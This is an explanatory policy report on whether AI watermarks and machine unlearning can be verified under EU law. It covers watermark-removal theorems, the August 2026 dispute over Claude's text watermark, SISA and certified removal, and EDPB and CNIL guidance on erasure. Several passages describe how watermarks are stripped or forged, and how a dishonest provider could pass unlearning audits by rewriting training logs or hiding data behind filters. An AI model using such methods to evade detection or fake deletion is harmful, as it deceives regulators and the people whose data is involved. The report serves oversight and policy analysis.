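Better engineering can improve these figures only up to a limit. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that an efficient attacker can defeat any watermark while keeping the quality of the output, under two main assumptions: the attacker can judge how good an output is, and can make small changes that often leave it as good as before. The version of the theorem in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) also requires that a chain of such changes can lead from any sufficiently good answer to any other.

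The proof relies on the fact that a detector that rarely flags unmarked text has to classify most good answers to a question as unmarked. Someone who can move freely among those answers will therefore probably end up at one without the mark. The theorem applies to image generators as well as language models.

The theorem's assumptions are idealised. Real attackers judge quality imperfectly, and insisting on high-quality output makes their task harder. *Sandcastles in the Storm* gives an example in which an attacker who aims for median-quality output succeeds at roughly half the maximum possible rate. But Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), who helped prove the theorem, wrote in *Watermarking in the Sand* that they expected its assumptions to become more likely to hold as AI systems improve.

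Watermarks can still be useful, as Delbianco and colleagues stress. Most people who paste a chatbot's answer into an essay or a product review aren't trying to remove the watermark, and they change few words or none. How often a detector catches their text depends on its length, the settings and the model, all of which testers can measure. In the same simulation, the detector confirmed the mark in 88% of unedited texts of about 1,600 tokens. So a watermark can be decent evidence about long text from people who don't try to evade detection, but poor evidence about propaganda from a well-equipped group.

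The theorem's main consequence for compliance is that a company cannot credibly tell a regulator that its watermark resists every attack that preserves quality. The company can still report which attacks it tried, how much effort they took and how often they succeeded.

### Text watermarks against the four EU criteria

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) compares families of text watermarks against the AI Act's four criteria and concludes that none yet meets all four. The paper draws on published results and reports no new tests. It leaves interoperability unscored because there was too little evidence, so its conclusion rests on weaknesses in the other three criteria.

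A single watermark setting rarely protects well against both forgery and rewording. If the seed depends on many preceding words, outsiders find it harder to learn the pattern and forge it, but rewording breaks it more easily. Designers can base the seed on fewer words to help the mark survive rewording, but this makes it easier to forge.

Souverain wrote before the European Commission defined the criteria. He took "effective" to include the quality of the model's output, which the Commission's definition leaves out, so some of the weaknesses he counted may not matter legally. The tension between surviving edits and resisting forgery still matters, because under the Code, copied marks are a threat that signatories may have to test for.

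He thought marks built into the model's weights were the most promising, but these too can become harder to detect after someone fine-tunes the model or merges it with another. This matters for open-weight models because their users can change the weights or generate text without the provider's watermarking software.

### Images and signed metadata

Images have more room for a hidden mark than text does, because software can slightly adjust many pixel values, while a sentence has a limited number of words to vary. Google and OpenAI have adopted SynthID watermarks for generated images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). Adoption shows that the companies find the method workable in their products, but a regulator would still need to know what share of marked images the detector finds after each common alteration, and what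 share of ordinary photographs it wrongly flags.

Signed metadata has a different pattern of errors. A signature is either valid or not, so checking it doesn't involve weighing probabilities or depend on the length of the content. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed record with a free tool from Anthropic. A valid record shows that Claude processed the file, though Claude may only have converted someone else's work. Files lose their metadata easily, so a missing record shows very little.

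The Code's two layers of marking can also conflict. Nemecek and colleagues point out that after someone edits a generated file, its signed metadata can contradict the watermark in its text. When two valid checks give opposite results, a reader needs to know which to believe.

Most people will encounter these marks, if at all, on social media and other platforms. A platform has to keep the mark when it processes an upload, read it, and then show users a label they will notice. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose comments Uuk summarises, says AI providers will need to work with platforms to make the marks visible. He also points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that content is AI-generated. If so, platforms that earn money from engagement have a reason to keep the label small.

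A provider's laboratory tests cannot settle whether its marks work in practice. Testers have to upload marked files to the main platforms, download them again, check whether the marks are still there and record what an ordinary user saw. An image that leaves the provider with two sound marks may lose both before it reaches its audience, and the provider may still have complied with Article 50(2).

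### The August 2026 dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic disclosed its text watermark on its support pages days after the EU duty began. Thousands of people argued about it online, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Within a week, a tool said to remove the watermark had more than ten thousand stars, a form of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

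Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024 with far less protest. But people already suspected hidden marks. In 2025 they found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI said were a side effect of training.

Users made four main complaints about Claude's watermark: it would make the output worse, especially code; it secretly identified users; it was too easy to remove to be useful; and it was impossible to avoid. Tests of the published method support neither of the last two complaints, which contradict each other. The watermark largely survives light edits, but a thorough rewrite removes it.

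The complaint that drew the most attention was about quality. Critics reasoned that software that influences word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting of the EU Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said this was why the drafters had discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The Code's glossary gives a different reason for the threshold, which is how reliable detection is at that length.

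The Gemini trial that Anthropic cited in its defence covered about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between watermarked and unwatermarked responses, and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Google DeepMind also ran a smaller study on an open-weight model, in which people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference. Google DeepMind published the data from the smaller study, so others can check it.

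Nemecek and colleagues' results suggest that the critics are largely wrong about the method. The watermark made no measurable difference to Gemma's code, which passed its tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without. Llama's pass rate showed a small but real drop, from 63.8% to 60.7%. These results don't show whether Claude's code got worse. To settle that, Anthropic would have to release matched answers from the same model with and without the watermark, which Nemecek and colleagues argue it could produce easily by changing a setting.

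Anthropic's explanation also doesn't make clear how much text the company marks. Anthropic wrote that where only one answer is right, as after "2 + 2 =", "the watermark isn't applied". Its software may switch the watermark off whenever the next word is predictable enough, or it may leave the watermark on but with no choice of words to influence. Readers would see the same answer either way. The difference matters to an authority because a low cut-off for predictability could leave a good deal of text unmarked, and Anthropic has not published a cut-off.

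Since August, researchers with access to Anthropic's detector have been able to begin measuring how often it misses Claude's text and how often it flags human writing. They still can't test the complaint about quality directly, because Anthropic gives users no way to turn the watermark off. Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test for the watermark on 20 November.

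## Can a trained model be made to forget data, and can anyone check?

Deletion is supposed to leave no trace of the data in the model, so anyone checking it has to show that nothing remains, rather than look for a known signal as they would with a watermark.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 patient records, and one patient then asks the hospital to delete hers. Erasing her entry from the database doesn't change the model. During training, software processed the records in small batches and, after each batch, slightly adjusted the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment started from the weights that earlier ones had produced. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that every adjustment after her record was used therefore depends implicitly on it, and that nobody has an efficient way to measure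 how much. The hospital therefore can't subtract her contribution from the weights. Training a second model without her record and comparing the two wouldn't isolate her contribution either, because training involves random choices, and two runs on identical records produce different weights.

A model may learn nothing recognisable from a record, or it may memorise the record and later repeat it word for word. The hospital can't tell which has happened from the training data alone. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and correction in machine learning, concludes that someone has to examine the model itself, and that reliably finding one person's data inside a model is still an open problem.

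### Four ways to respond

| Response | What the company changes | What supports the claim of deletion | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new model without the data | The procedure itself, if the company followed it | Cost |
| Partial retraining (SISA) | Retrains only the part that used the data | The procedure itself, if the company followed it | Needs planning before training, and can reduce accuracy |
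| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the existing weights | Test results, or a proof for some kinds of model | Traces may remain, and the model may get worse |
| Output filter | Adds software around the model | Tests of what the filter blocks | The data's influence stays in the model |

*Full retraining* is the standard for judging the other methods. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as successful when training on a record and then unlearning it produces the same distribution of models as training without it. They compare distributions because even honest retraining produces a slightly different model each time.

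Retraining a large language model for every deletion request would be extremely expensive. It costs much less for a company that has only *fine-tuned* somebody else's model, meaning that it trained the model a little further on its own data. That company can go back to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning without the record. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that a company that can afford this can simply deploy the retrained model. But repeating the fine-tuning doesn't remove the effect of any data the original developer used.

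Retraining also can't remove information that a model can infer from other data. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that a generative model may still reveal confidential information after exact unlearning if the remaining data imply it. For example, the hospital's retrained model may still link the patient to her illness if a colleague's record mentions it.

#### Retraining only one part

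Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method called SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

1. The company divides its training data into parts, or *shards*, so that each record sits in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. In use, the system combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
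4. When someone asks for deletion, the company returns to the copy it saved before that person's slice and retrains that one model from there.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires at most a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. The saving shrinks as requests increase. If 20 deletions fall at random, the chance that a given shard is unaffected is 0.95^20, or about 36%. On average, the deletions affect about 64% of the shards, or nearly 13 of them. With 60 deletions the figure is 95%, so the company saves little compared with retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard.

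A company that handles the 20 requests one at a time would retrain 20 shards, which is about as much work as one full retraining. Handling them together takes less work, but the people who made the requests wait longer.

In their experiments, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points on a measure that accepts a correct label anywhere in the model's five best guesses. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss of accuracy to about two points.

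These systems sorted things into categories. A vote among 20 models suits that task better than it suits a chatbot that writes paragraphs. Each of the 20 models also learns from only a twentieth of the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, calls SISA's overhead prohibitive for large language models.

#### Adjusting the model, or filtering its output

Some approximate methods train the model to do worse on the unwanted data, some make it more likely to give other answers, and others change how it represents a subject internally. The resulting model usually performs worse than a retrained one, according to Grasshoff and colleagues, and may get worse quickly as the company removes more data.

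Unlearning can also expose the person who asked for it. Someone who queries the model before and after a deletion can compare the answers, and in some studies researchers reconstructed the deleted data this way. Exact unlearning methods carry this risk too. A company that publishes a new version after every request gives outsiders more to compare than one that releases updates in batches.

If a chatbot starts giving out someone's home address, an output filter can stop most of the harm the same day. But the address remains in the model and may come out if somebody gets round the filter or runs the model without it. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that change the model's weights. Grasshoff and colleagues see filters mainly as an emergency measure for when every other measure would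 be disproportionate.

### What a mathematical guarantee promises

Some approximate methods come with a proof. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) set out the usual standard in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. For every possible outcome, it requires that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome after removal) ÷ P(outcome after retraining without the record) ≤ e^ε

An "outcome" is any set of models that training might produce, so the limit also applies to anything a person could observe by examining the model. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and it is zero for exact unlearning.

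Because ε is an exponent, values that look modest can mean very little protection. The table uses the example of an outcome that would occur 1% of the time after retraining. The last column shows the most confident an observer could be about which model they had received, if they were equally likely to get the retrained model or the adjusted one.

| ε | Largest factor | Permitted probability of the 1% outcome | Observer's greatest possible confidence |
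|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1 | about 1.1 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | about 2.7 | 0.4% to 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | about 148 | 0.007% to 99% | 99.3% |

(At ε = 5, the upper limit is 99% because the guarantee also covers the opposite outcome.)

With an ε of 0.1, the adjusted model is almost impossible to tell from a retrained one, but with an ε of 5, the guarantee allows an outcome that is rare for the retrained model to be almost certain for the adjusted one. A company could truthfully advertise "certified removal" in both cases, so a certificate that doesn't state ε is almost useless as compliance evidence. A common, looser version of the guarantee adds a second number, δ (delta), which roughly limits the chance that the guarantee fails altogether, so a regulator needs both numbers in that case.

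Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, as a simple credit score does. Their method calculates how to correct the model when a record is removed, and random noise hides any remaining error. The company has to add the noise during the original training, so it can't obtain the certificate for a model trained without it. In the worst case, the remaining error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so a certificate for one deletion doesn't automatically cover a hundred. In ordinary least-squares regression, the correction is exact and needs no noise.

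They also show that getting close to the retrained weights isn't enough. Suppose a model has one weight that stays at exactly zero unless a certain record was in the training data. An approximate method might shrink that weight from 2 to 0.001, but anyone who sees that it isn't zero knows that the company used the record.

For other models, the position is roughly this:

- Nearest-neighbour systems, which compare each new case with stored examples, are easy. The company deletes the example.
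- Most proofs for approximate methods require a *convex* loss, which means that the model's errors form a single valley with one lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this.
- A handful of recent methods do cover neural networks, generally by adding noise in a controlled way. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested two of them, in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, on a small image classifier with about 55% accuracy, which is a very long way from a commercial language model.

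#### Checking a claimed ε

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built an audit for such claims. It repeatedly trains a model on a random half of some candidate data, runs the unlearning method, and then guesses from the result which half the model was trained on. If the guesses are right too often, ε must exceed a certain value.

The two certified methods scored close to zero on the audit. Methods without a certificate often scored above 50. The score is an exponent, and e^50 has 22 digits. The worst result, at least 142.5, came from a method whose inventors had proved a guarantee that holds for convex losses but not for neural networks. A company could easily make the same mistake by citing a valid theorem for a model it doesn't cover.

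The audit can expose a false claim of forgetting, but a low score doesn't confirm that the data was forgotten. The audit also returned about zero for one certified method at a setting of ε = 100,000, which provides no meaningful guarantee. The same uncertified method scored 0.17 on a text model trained on Shakespeare but about 80 on the image classifier, so a good result on one data set didn't carry over to another. The audit also needs dozens of training runs, which nobody could afford for a large language model.

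### Personal data, copyrighted text and dangerous skills

Companies use the word "unlearning" for several tasks. Marino and colleagues distinguish removing individual data points from removing whole classes, features shared by many data points, and knowledge that has no direct link to particular training data. The right test depends on the task and on the legal reason for the removal. For instance, a company that unlearns mislabelled examples to make a medical model more accurate needs to show improved accuracy rather than privacy guarantees.

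| What the company has to remove | What a test should establish | A result that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's data | The model behaves like one trained without the records and doesn't give out the person's details | The chatbot refuses to discuss the person |
| A copyrighted text | The model can't reproduce passages or close copies, whatever the prompt | The company deleted its copy of the book |
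| A dangerous skill | Users can't get the help in any form, including after further training | The model fails a multiple-choice exam |

For a person's data, the company usually has identifiable records to remove, and a model retrained without them is the natural comparison.

A copyrighted novel is harder to separate from the rest of the training data because reviews, study guides and fan sites quote it. A model retrained without the book may still produce its best-known lines, so how much of the novel a model can reproduce matters more than how closely it resembles a retrained one. Whether a model that can't reproduce the novel also satisfies copyright law is a separate question.

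A capable model could assemble a dangerous skill from ordinary textbooks, so proof that the company removed certain files doesn't show that the skill is gone. The test has to measure what users can get the model to do, including users who are trying hard. It doesn't have to establish whether a particular article influenced the weights.

### Why tests of language models have been inconclusive

Large language models have no usable certificate of forgetting, so companies and researchers rely on tests. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined those tests in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They used three small language models, two common unlearning methods, a set of questions about invented authors, and a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology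 and other fields.

A typical test uses an optimised prompt or further training to draw out knowledge that a model has supposedly lost. If the model gives the right answers, the tester concludes that unlearning failed. Feng and colleagues found several ways this test can mislead.

**The test prompt may supply the answers.** In a control experiment, an optimised prompt raised the score of a model that had not undergone unlearning from 39.9% to 53.8% on the biology questions, although nothing had been removed that the prompt could restore. The prompt might have carried the answers itself. By a rough calculation, a 100-token prompt of this kind can hold about 1,500 bits, and getting 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions right takes only about 1,430. This doesn't prove that the prompt contained the answers, but a tester can't rule it out.

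**Further training can raise a model's score on facts it was never taught.** In one experiment, researchers trained a model on questions about some invented authors and then asked it about others. The model had been built before the questions were written, so it couldn't have known anything about these people. Its score rose anyway, presumably because the questions share patterns that help with guessing. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would wrongly conclude that it had kept the information.

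**The scoring method can decide the result.** In one test, researchers applied an optimised prompt to an unlearned model. The model got 53.9% right when scored on which letter it favoured (A, B, C or D), but 26.3% when scored on its written answers. The scoring method also changed which of two unlearning methods looked better. On written answers, one of them seemed to leave the model with more hazardous knowledge than before.

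These errors can make unlearning look more or less successful than it was, so the study shows that many reported successes and failures are unreliable, not that unlearning fails. It covered few methods and used academic benchmarks, but that is enough to show that the tests can go wrong. Its most useful recommendation for regulators is that testers should report results across several question formats, because a company that reports only one may have picked the format that makes its results look best.

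Some experiments still provide strong evidence that unlearning can fail. In an earlier experiment that Feng and colleagues discuss, unlearning reduced a model's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, little better than guessing. A small amount of further training raised it to 62.4%. So little training could hardly have taught the model that much biology, which suggests that unlearning had left most of the knowledge in place. Compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, can also restore knowledge, because rounding may cancel the small changes that unlearning made. Companies routinely fine-tune and compress models before releasing them, so the results of a test done just after unlearning may not apply to the released product.

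The same confusion exists outside language models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the ways of verifying unlearning and finds no common standard. It divides the methods into behavioural checks, which study a model's answers, and parametric checks, which study its weights or quantities derived from them. A model can pass one check and fail another, so a company can run several and publish the best result.

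### Why the weights alone cannot prove deletion

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a deeper problem that better tests wouldn't solve. Even an inspector who could read every weight in the hospital's model couldn't tell from the weights whether the hospital had used the patient's record.

Each training step averages the adjustments computed from a batch of records, and different batches can have almost the same average. A batch without the patient's record may therefore change the weights in practically the same way as the batch that contained it, so training with or without her record could produce the same model.

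Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and the one whose brick is in the castle wants it back, the builder can give her the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle alone. Someone who inspects the castle can't tell whose brick is in it.

This undermines a common definition of approximate unlearning, under which a company succeeds if it reaches weights that training without the data could have produced. The original model may already meet that definition, so the company could do nothing and claim success.

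A training log, which lists the batches and saves copies of the model along the way, doesn't solve the problem because the company keeps the log. A dishonest company could rewrite the entries that involve the record and keep the steps plausible. Thudi and colleagues showed that this is feasible for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The rewritten steps differed from the real ones by about a millionth on their measure. An inspector has to tolerate small differences because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

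The experiment doesn't show that anyone could do this for a large language model, or that a rewritten log would pass every possible check. The mathematical result shows that matching data sets exist under certain conditions, but not how to find them for a given model. Even so, a company that offers its model's weights or its log as evidence has not proved deletion.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether data has been deleted depends on the procedure the company ran. An auditor can check whether the procedure a company claims to have used would remove the data's influence, and whether the company ran it. Even when a method is certified, somebody has to confirm that the company used it, because the certificate only describes an algorithm. Thudi and colleagues hope for *verifiable computation*, techniques that let an outsider confirm that a company ran a particular calculation on particular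 data. They acknowledge that a company might still run a genuine calculation on substitute data, so the auditor would also have to know where the data came from.

The argument is about proof, and it is less alarming for privacy than it sounds. If the model would very probably have come out the same without the patient's record, it reveals little about her. Showing only that it could have come out the same is much weaker, and the standard of Guo and colleagues is meant to measure that difference. An authority handling her complaint therefore needs an audit of the process to learn whether the hospital did what it promised, and tests of the model to learn whether strangers can still extract her details.

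### What improved in 2026

The most useful advance is a way to test whether deletion checks work. Gulati and Wunder studied a common check that compares a model's response to deleted records with its response to records it was never trained on. A score of 0.5 means the check can't distinguish the two groups, which people usually take as a sign that deletion worked.

The researchers ran the check on models retrained without the deleted records, so they knew the right answer in advance. On a benchmark of scientific papers, the scores were close to 0.5, as they should be. On a benchmark of books, they were 0.257 for one model and 0.122 for another, so even properly retrained models would have failed the check.

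The likely cause was that the "deleted" records came from books the original models had probably been trained on before the experiment, while the "unused" ones came from books they probably hadn't. When the researchers compared like with like, the score moved to 0.523, but they did this only after seeing the problem, and only for one combination of benchmark and model.

They then applied three approximate methods to a model on the papers benchmark, where the check worked. To pass, a method had to meet three conditions, besides finishing its run without numerical errors:

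- The check could no longer separate deleted records from unused ones.
- The model's predictions on the deleted records moved at least half as far as retraining would have moved them, while its predictions on other training records barely changed.
- *Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by no more than 10%.

None of the settings tested passed, though the check alone would have approved some badly damaged models, because a model that predicts all text poorly no longer treats the deleted records differently. A regulator who sees only the check's score could therefore accept a badly damaged model as compliant.

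This approach needs a few retrained models to validate the check, but not a new one for every request. That makes it practical for fine-tuned models, and Gulati and Wunder tried it on fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The comparison model would usually cost too much for a commercial model's original training, which uses enormous data sets.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, asked whether a company could also give the person who requested deletion evidence of it. They scored eleven methods for language models on four criteria: forgetting the data, keeping the model useful, hiding the deletion from outsiders, and producing evidence of the deletion. No method met all four, though three failed only on usefulness.

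The paper's own remedy scores much better, but it deserves caution as evidence of compliance. The method first trains the model, where necessary, until a chosen measure clearly separates the deleted data from the rest. When a user then asks a question, the original model generates an answer, and the system rejects answers that resemble the deleted material. The evidence is strong partly because the company trained the model to produce it. The original model, which learned from the deleted data, stays in use behind what amounts to a sophisticated filter. A person who receives this evidence could reasonably believe that the company had removed her data when it had not.

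Other researchers have started to look inside models. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls current audits superficial because they mostly examine output, and warns of "shallow unlearning" that gives a false sense of privacy. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) confirm in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a dishonest provider can usually pass checks based only on the model's answers. They instead compare the model's internal activity before and after unlearning. Their method was correct 98.9% of the time in one group of experiments and 94.9% in another. To use it, an auditor would need access to the internals of both versions of the model, and would have to make sure that the version they inspect is the one customers use.

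Even a thorough audit of that kind covers only one company's model. Other companies may already have downloaded it, fine-tuned it, merged it with another model and passed the result on. Grasshoff and colleagues call these descendants "models in the dark", because companies in such a chain typically know little about anyone beyond their immediate suppliers and customers. If the hospital had shared its model before the patient asked for deletion, retraining its own copy would leave her data's influence in the copies others hold and in the models built from them.

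## What do privacy regulators accept as deletion from an AI model?

The hospital's patient would base her request on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a review of how organisations handle erasure requests, lists six grounds for making one:

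- the organisation no longer needs the data
- the person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data
- the person successfully objects to the use
- the organisation processed the data unlawfully
- another law requires erasure
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent

An organisation can refuse to delete data it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation, a public task, public health, archiving, research or legal claims. Technical difficulty and cost are not on that list. The law may require the hospital to keep the patient's medical file, but that doesn't in itself justify keeping her data in a model.

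### Can a model contain personal data?

If a model contains no personal data, a patient has no right under Article 17 of the GDPR to have anything erased from it. A company can argue that its model contains none because it is only a set of weights, in which nobody could look up a patient's name. Hamburg's data protection authority took broadly this view of language models in a discussion paper of July 2024.

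In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) concluded that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Some models can't be, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate her.

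For other models to count as anonymous, the likelihood of two events must be "insignificant" for every person whose data went into the training:

1. Someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains it, deliberately or by accident, by asking the model questions.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else, including people who were never meant to have access, is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model. They may demand tougher tests for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use. A low average leak rate isn't enough, because the hospital's model exposes a patient even if it repeats only one of its 100,000 records.

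Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, what regulators accept as deletion from an AI model may depend on which party is involved. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data set can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another.

#### What a company has to show

A company that claims its model is anonymous needs documents to support the claim. Ideally, an authority should find:

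- data protection impact assessments, or the reasons for not doing one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer
- the measures taken to make identification less likely, for each source of training data, and the threats the company had in mind
- an analysis of how well the model should resist attack in theory, including how the amount of training data compares with the number of parameters
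- test reports that state who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results
- whatever the company told the model's users about the remaining risks

The EDPB treats no item on this list as conclusive, so the list is not a safe harbour. It also treats passing a test against well-known attacks as evidence only of resistance to those attacks. For example, testing whether a model recites training records does not show whether an outsider could work out that a particular person's record was among them.

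If an authority can't confirm from the evidence that a company took effective measures, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The EDPB puts no number on "insignificant" and prescribes no test, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same model. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, told Euronews (2024) that such broad discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

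#### If the training was unlawful

An authority can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the data concerned. If that data can't be erased on its own, the authority may order the company to erase the whole training set, the model or both. Any such order must be proportionate. Authorities can consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They can also consider that the company could correct the breach by retraining the model.

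Whether anyone may go on using the model depends on what it still contains:

- If it still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority decides case by case, and the unlawful training can count against the company.
- If another company uses it, that company should have made an appropriate check of how the developer got the data, for instance whether it came from a data breach.
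- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, so the earlier breach should not affect its use. The authority can still penalise the training.

A finding of anonymity is therefore very valuable to a company that broke the law, because the company may then be able to keep the model. The EDPB insists that asserting anonymity is not enough, but the technical evidence would come largely from tests that cover only known attacks.

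Unlearning has a small role in the Opinion. The EDPB lists it among the extra measures that can help a company justify its processing, and refers to techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". It does not say that a company using these techniques has erased any personal data.

### The July 2026 draft on web scraping

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover companies that automatically collect web pages to train models. In paragraph 60, the EDPB acknowledges that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training, and it lists this among the ways scraping can harm people. Greater harm makes it harder for a company to rely on its *legitimate interests*, the legal basis that scrapers often use because they can't realistically get consent from everyone.

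Paragraph 74 covers a narrower problem, which is sensitive data that a company scrapes by accident, such as information about someone's health, ethnic origin or political opinions. Suppose a scraper picks up a forum post in which a man describes his depression under his own name. The company's duties fall into four stages:

1. *Before collection*, it should set precise criteria, filter out sensitive data and exclude certain kinds of website.
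2. *After collection*, it should delete the post from the data set as soon as it identifies it, including when the man asks and plausibly shows that the post concerns his health.
3. *During development*, it should prevent people from extracting such data, provide assurance that the model resists state-of-the-art privacy attacks, and filter the output.
4. *Once the model is in use*, it should monitor the output constantly. If the man's depression comes up, it should act immediately, for example by strengthening the filter or blocking certain prompts.

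Only the second stage erases anything, and it erases it from the data set rather than the model. If the company discovers the post after training, it can delete its copy, but the immediate remedy for the model is a filter. The EDPB wants companies to consider unlearning in the longer term. If unlearning can eventually guarantee deletion, it may become an alternative to filters or retraining.

The three closing paragraphs require companies to show that their measures work, check them regularly and keep up with the state of the art. They don't mention individual rights. Elsewhere the draft suggests opt-out lists and notes that a company that doesn't need to identify the people in its data can decline most requests until the person asking supplies identifying details. It doesn't explain how a company should answer a request to erase data from a trained model.

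The draft's wording may still change. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year. Legislation may also make the draft out of date. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the EU's Digital Omnibus proposals would create an explicit legal basis for leftover sensitive data, subject to robust safeguards.

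### Does hiding data count as erasing it?

The measures in paragraph 74 mostly control whether anyone can get the data out of the model. The EDPB bases this approach on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the search engine had to check a search result when the person concerned asked.

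Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), published by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that the comparison leaves out why the court was flexible. It argues that a search engine can remove a result for one person, who can then check that it has gone, whereas a model's developer can only filter what the model produces. The objection is strong, but the EDPB limits the comparison to accidental collection and to processing that resembles a search engine's.

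Privacy World goes too far when it also argues that filters do nothing to reduce the interference with people's rights because the data remains in the weights. A filter that stops strangers from learning about the man's depression prevents what is probably the harm he fears most.

By the EDPB's reasoning, an output filter alone shouldn't satisfy a valid erasure request. A model that isn't anonymous contains personal data, and the filter doesn't remove that data. The EDPB acknowledged in Opinion 28/2024 that measures aimed at a model's output may do nothing to prevent direct extraction of personal data from the model.

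A company could also satisfy the law by making its model resistant to extraction. If nobody could realistically get anyone's data out of the model, either from the weights or by asking questions, the model would be anonymous and there would be nothing left to erase. But the company would have to show this for everyone in the training data, which is harder than showing that it dealt with one man's post.

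Privacy World concludes that the draft in substance requires companies to have a good record of diligence, and that the EDPB should say so openly. If the duty is to take listed precautions, the man has to show in a dispute that the company skipped one, whereas a duty to erase would let him complain that his data is still there, however careful the company was.

### What the French regulator accepts

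France's data protection authority, the CNIL, considers retraining the most effective response to requests about trained models (*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, 2026). Companies may save up requests and retrain periodically, and can use a filter until the next retraining. They normally have one month to respond, or up to three if the requests are complex or numerous.

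If retraining would be disproportionate, the company can rely on the filter in the long term, provided it demonstrates that the filter is effective and robust. The CNIL takes "robust" to mean that nobody can circumvent the filter. Few filters would meet this standard if authorities applied it literally, because people have found ways around many of them.

The CNIL weighs the risk to the person against the cost to the company. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that accurately describes his public role, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining would cost so much. In another, an insurance model reveals what a claimant received in a settlement, and the company must in principle offer her a solution.

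Article 17 has no exception for cost, but the CNIL takes cost into account by treating most erasure requests as a consequence of the right to object, which a company can resist if it has compelling legitimate grounds. This reasoning is fairly convincing for data the company used lawfully, but less so for data it used unlawfully, because unlawful use is a separate ground for erasure that doesn't involve weighing the company's interests. Some legal scholars, whose work Grasshoff and colleagues discuss, argue that Article 17 entitles people to demand full retraining.

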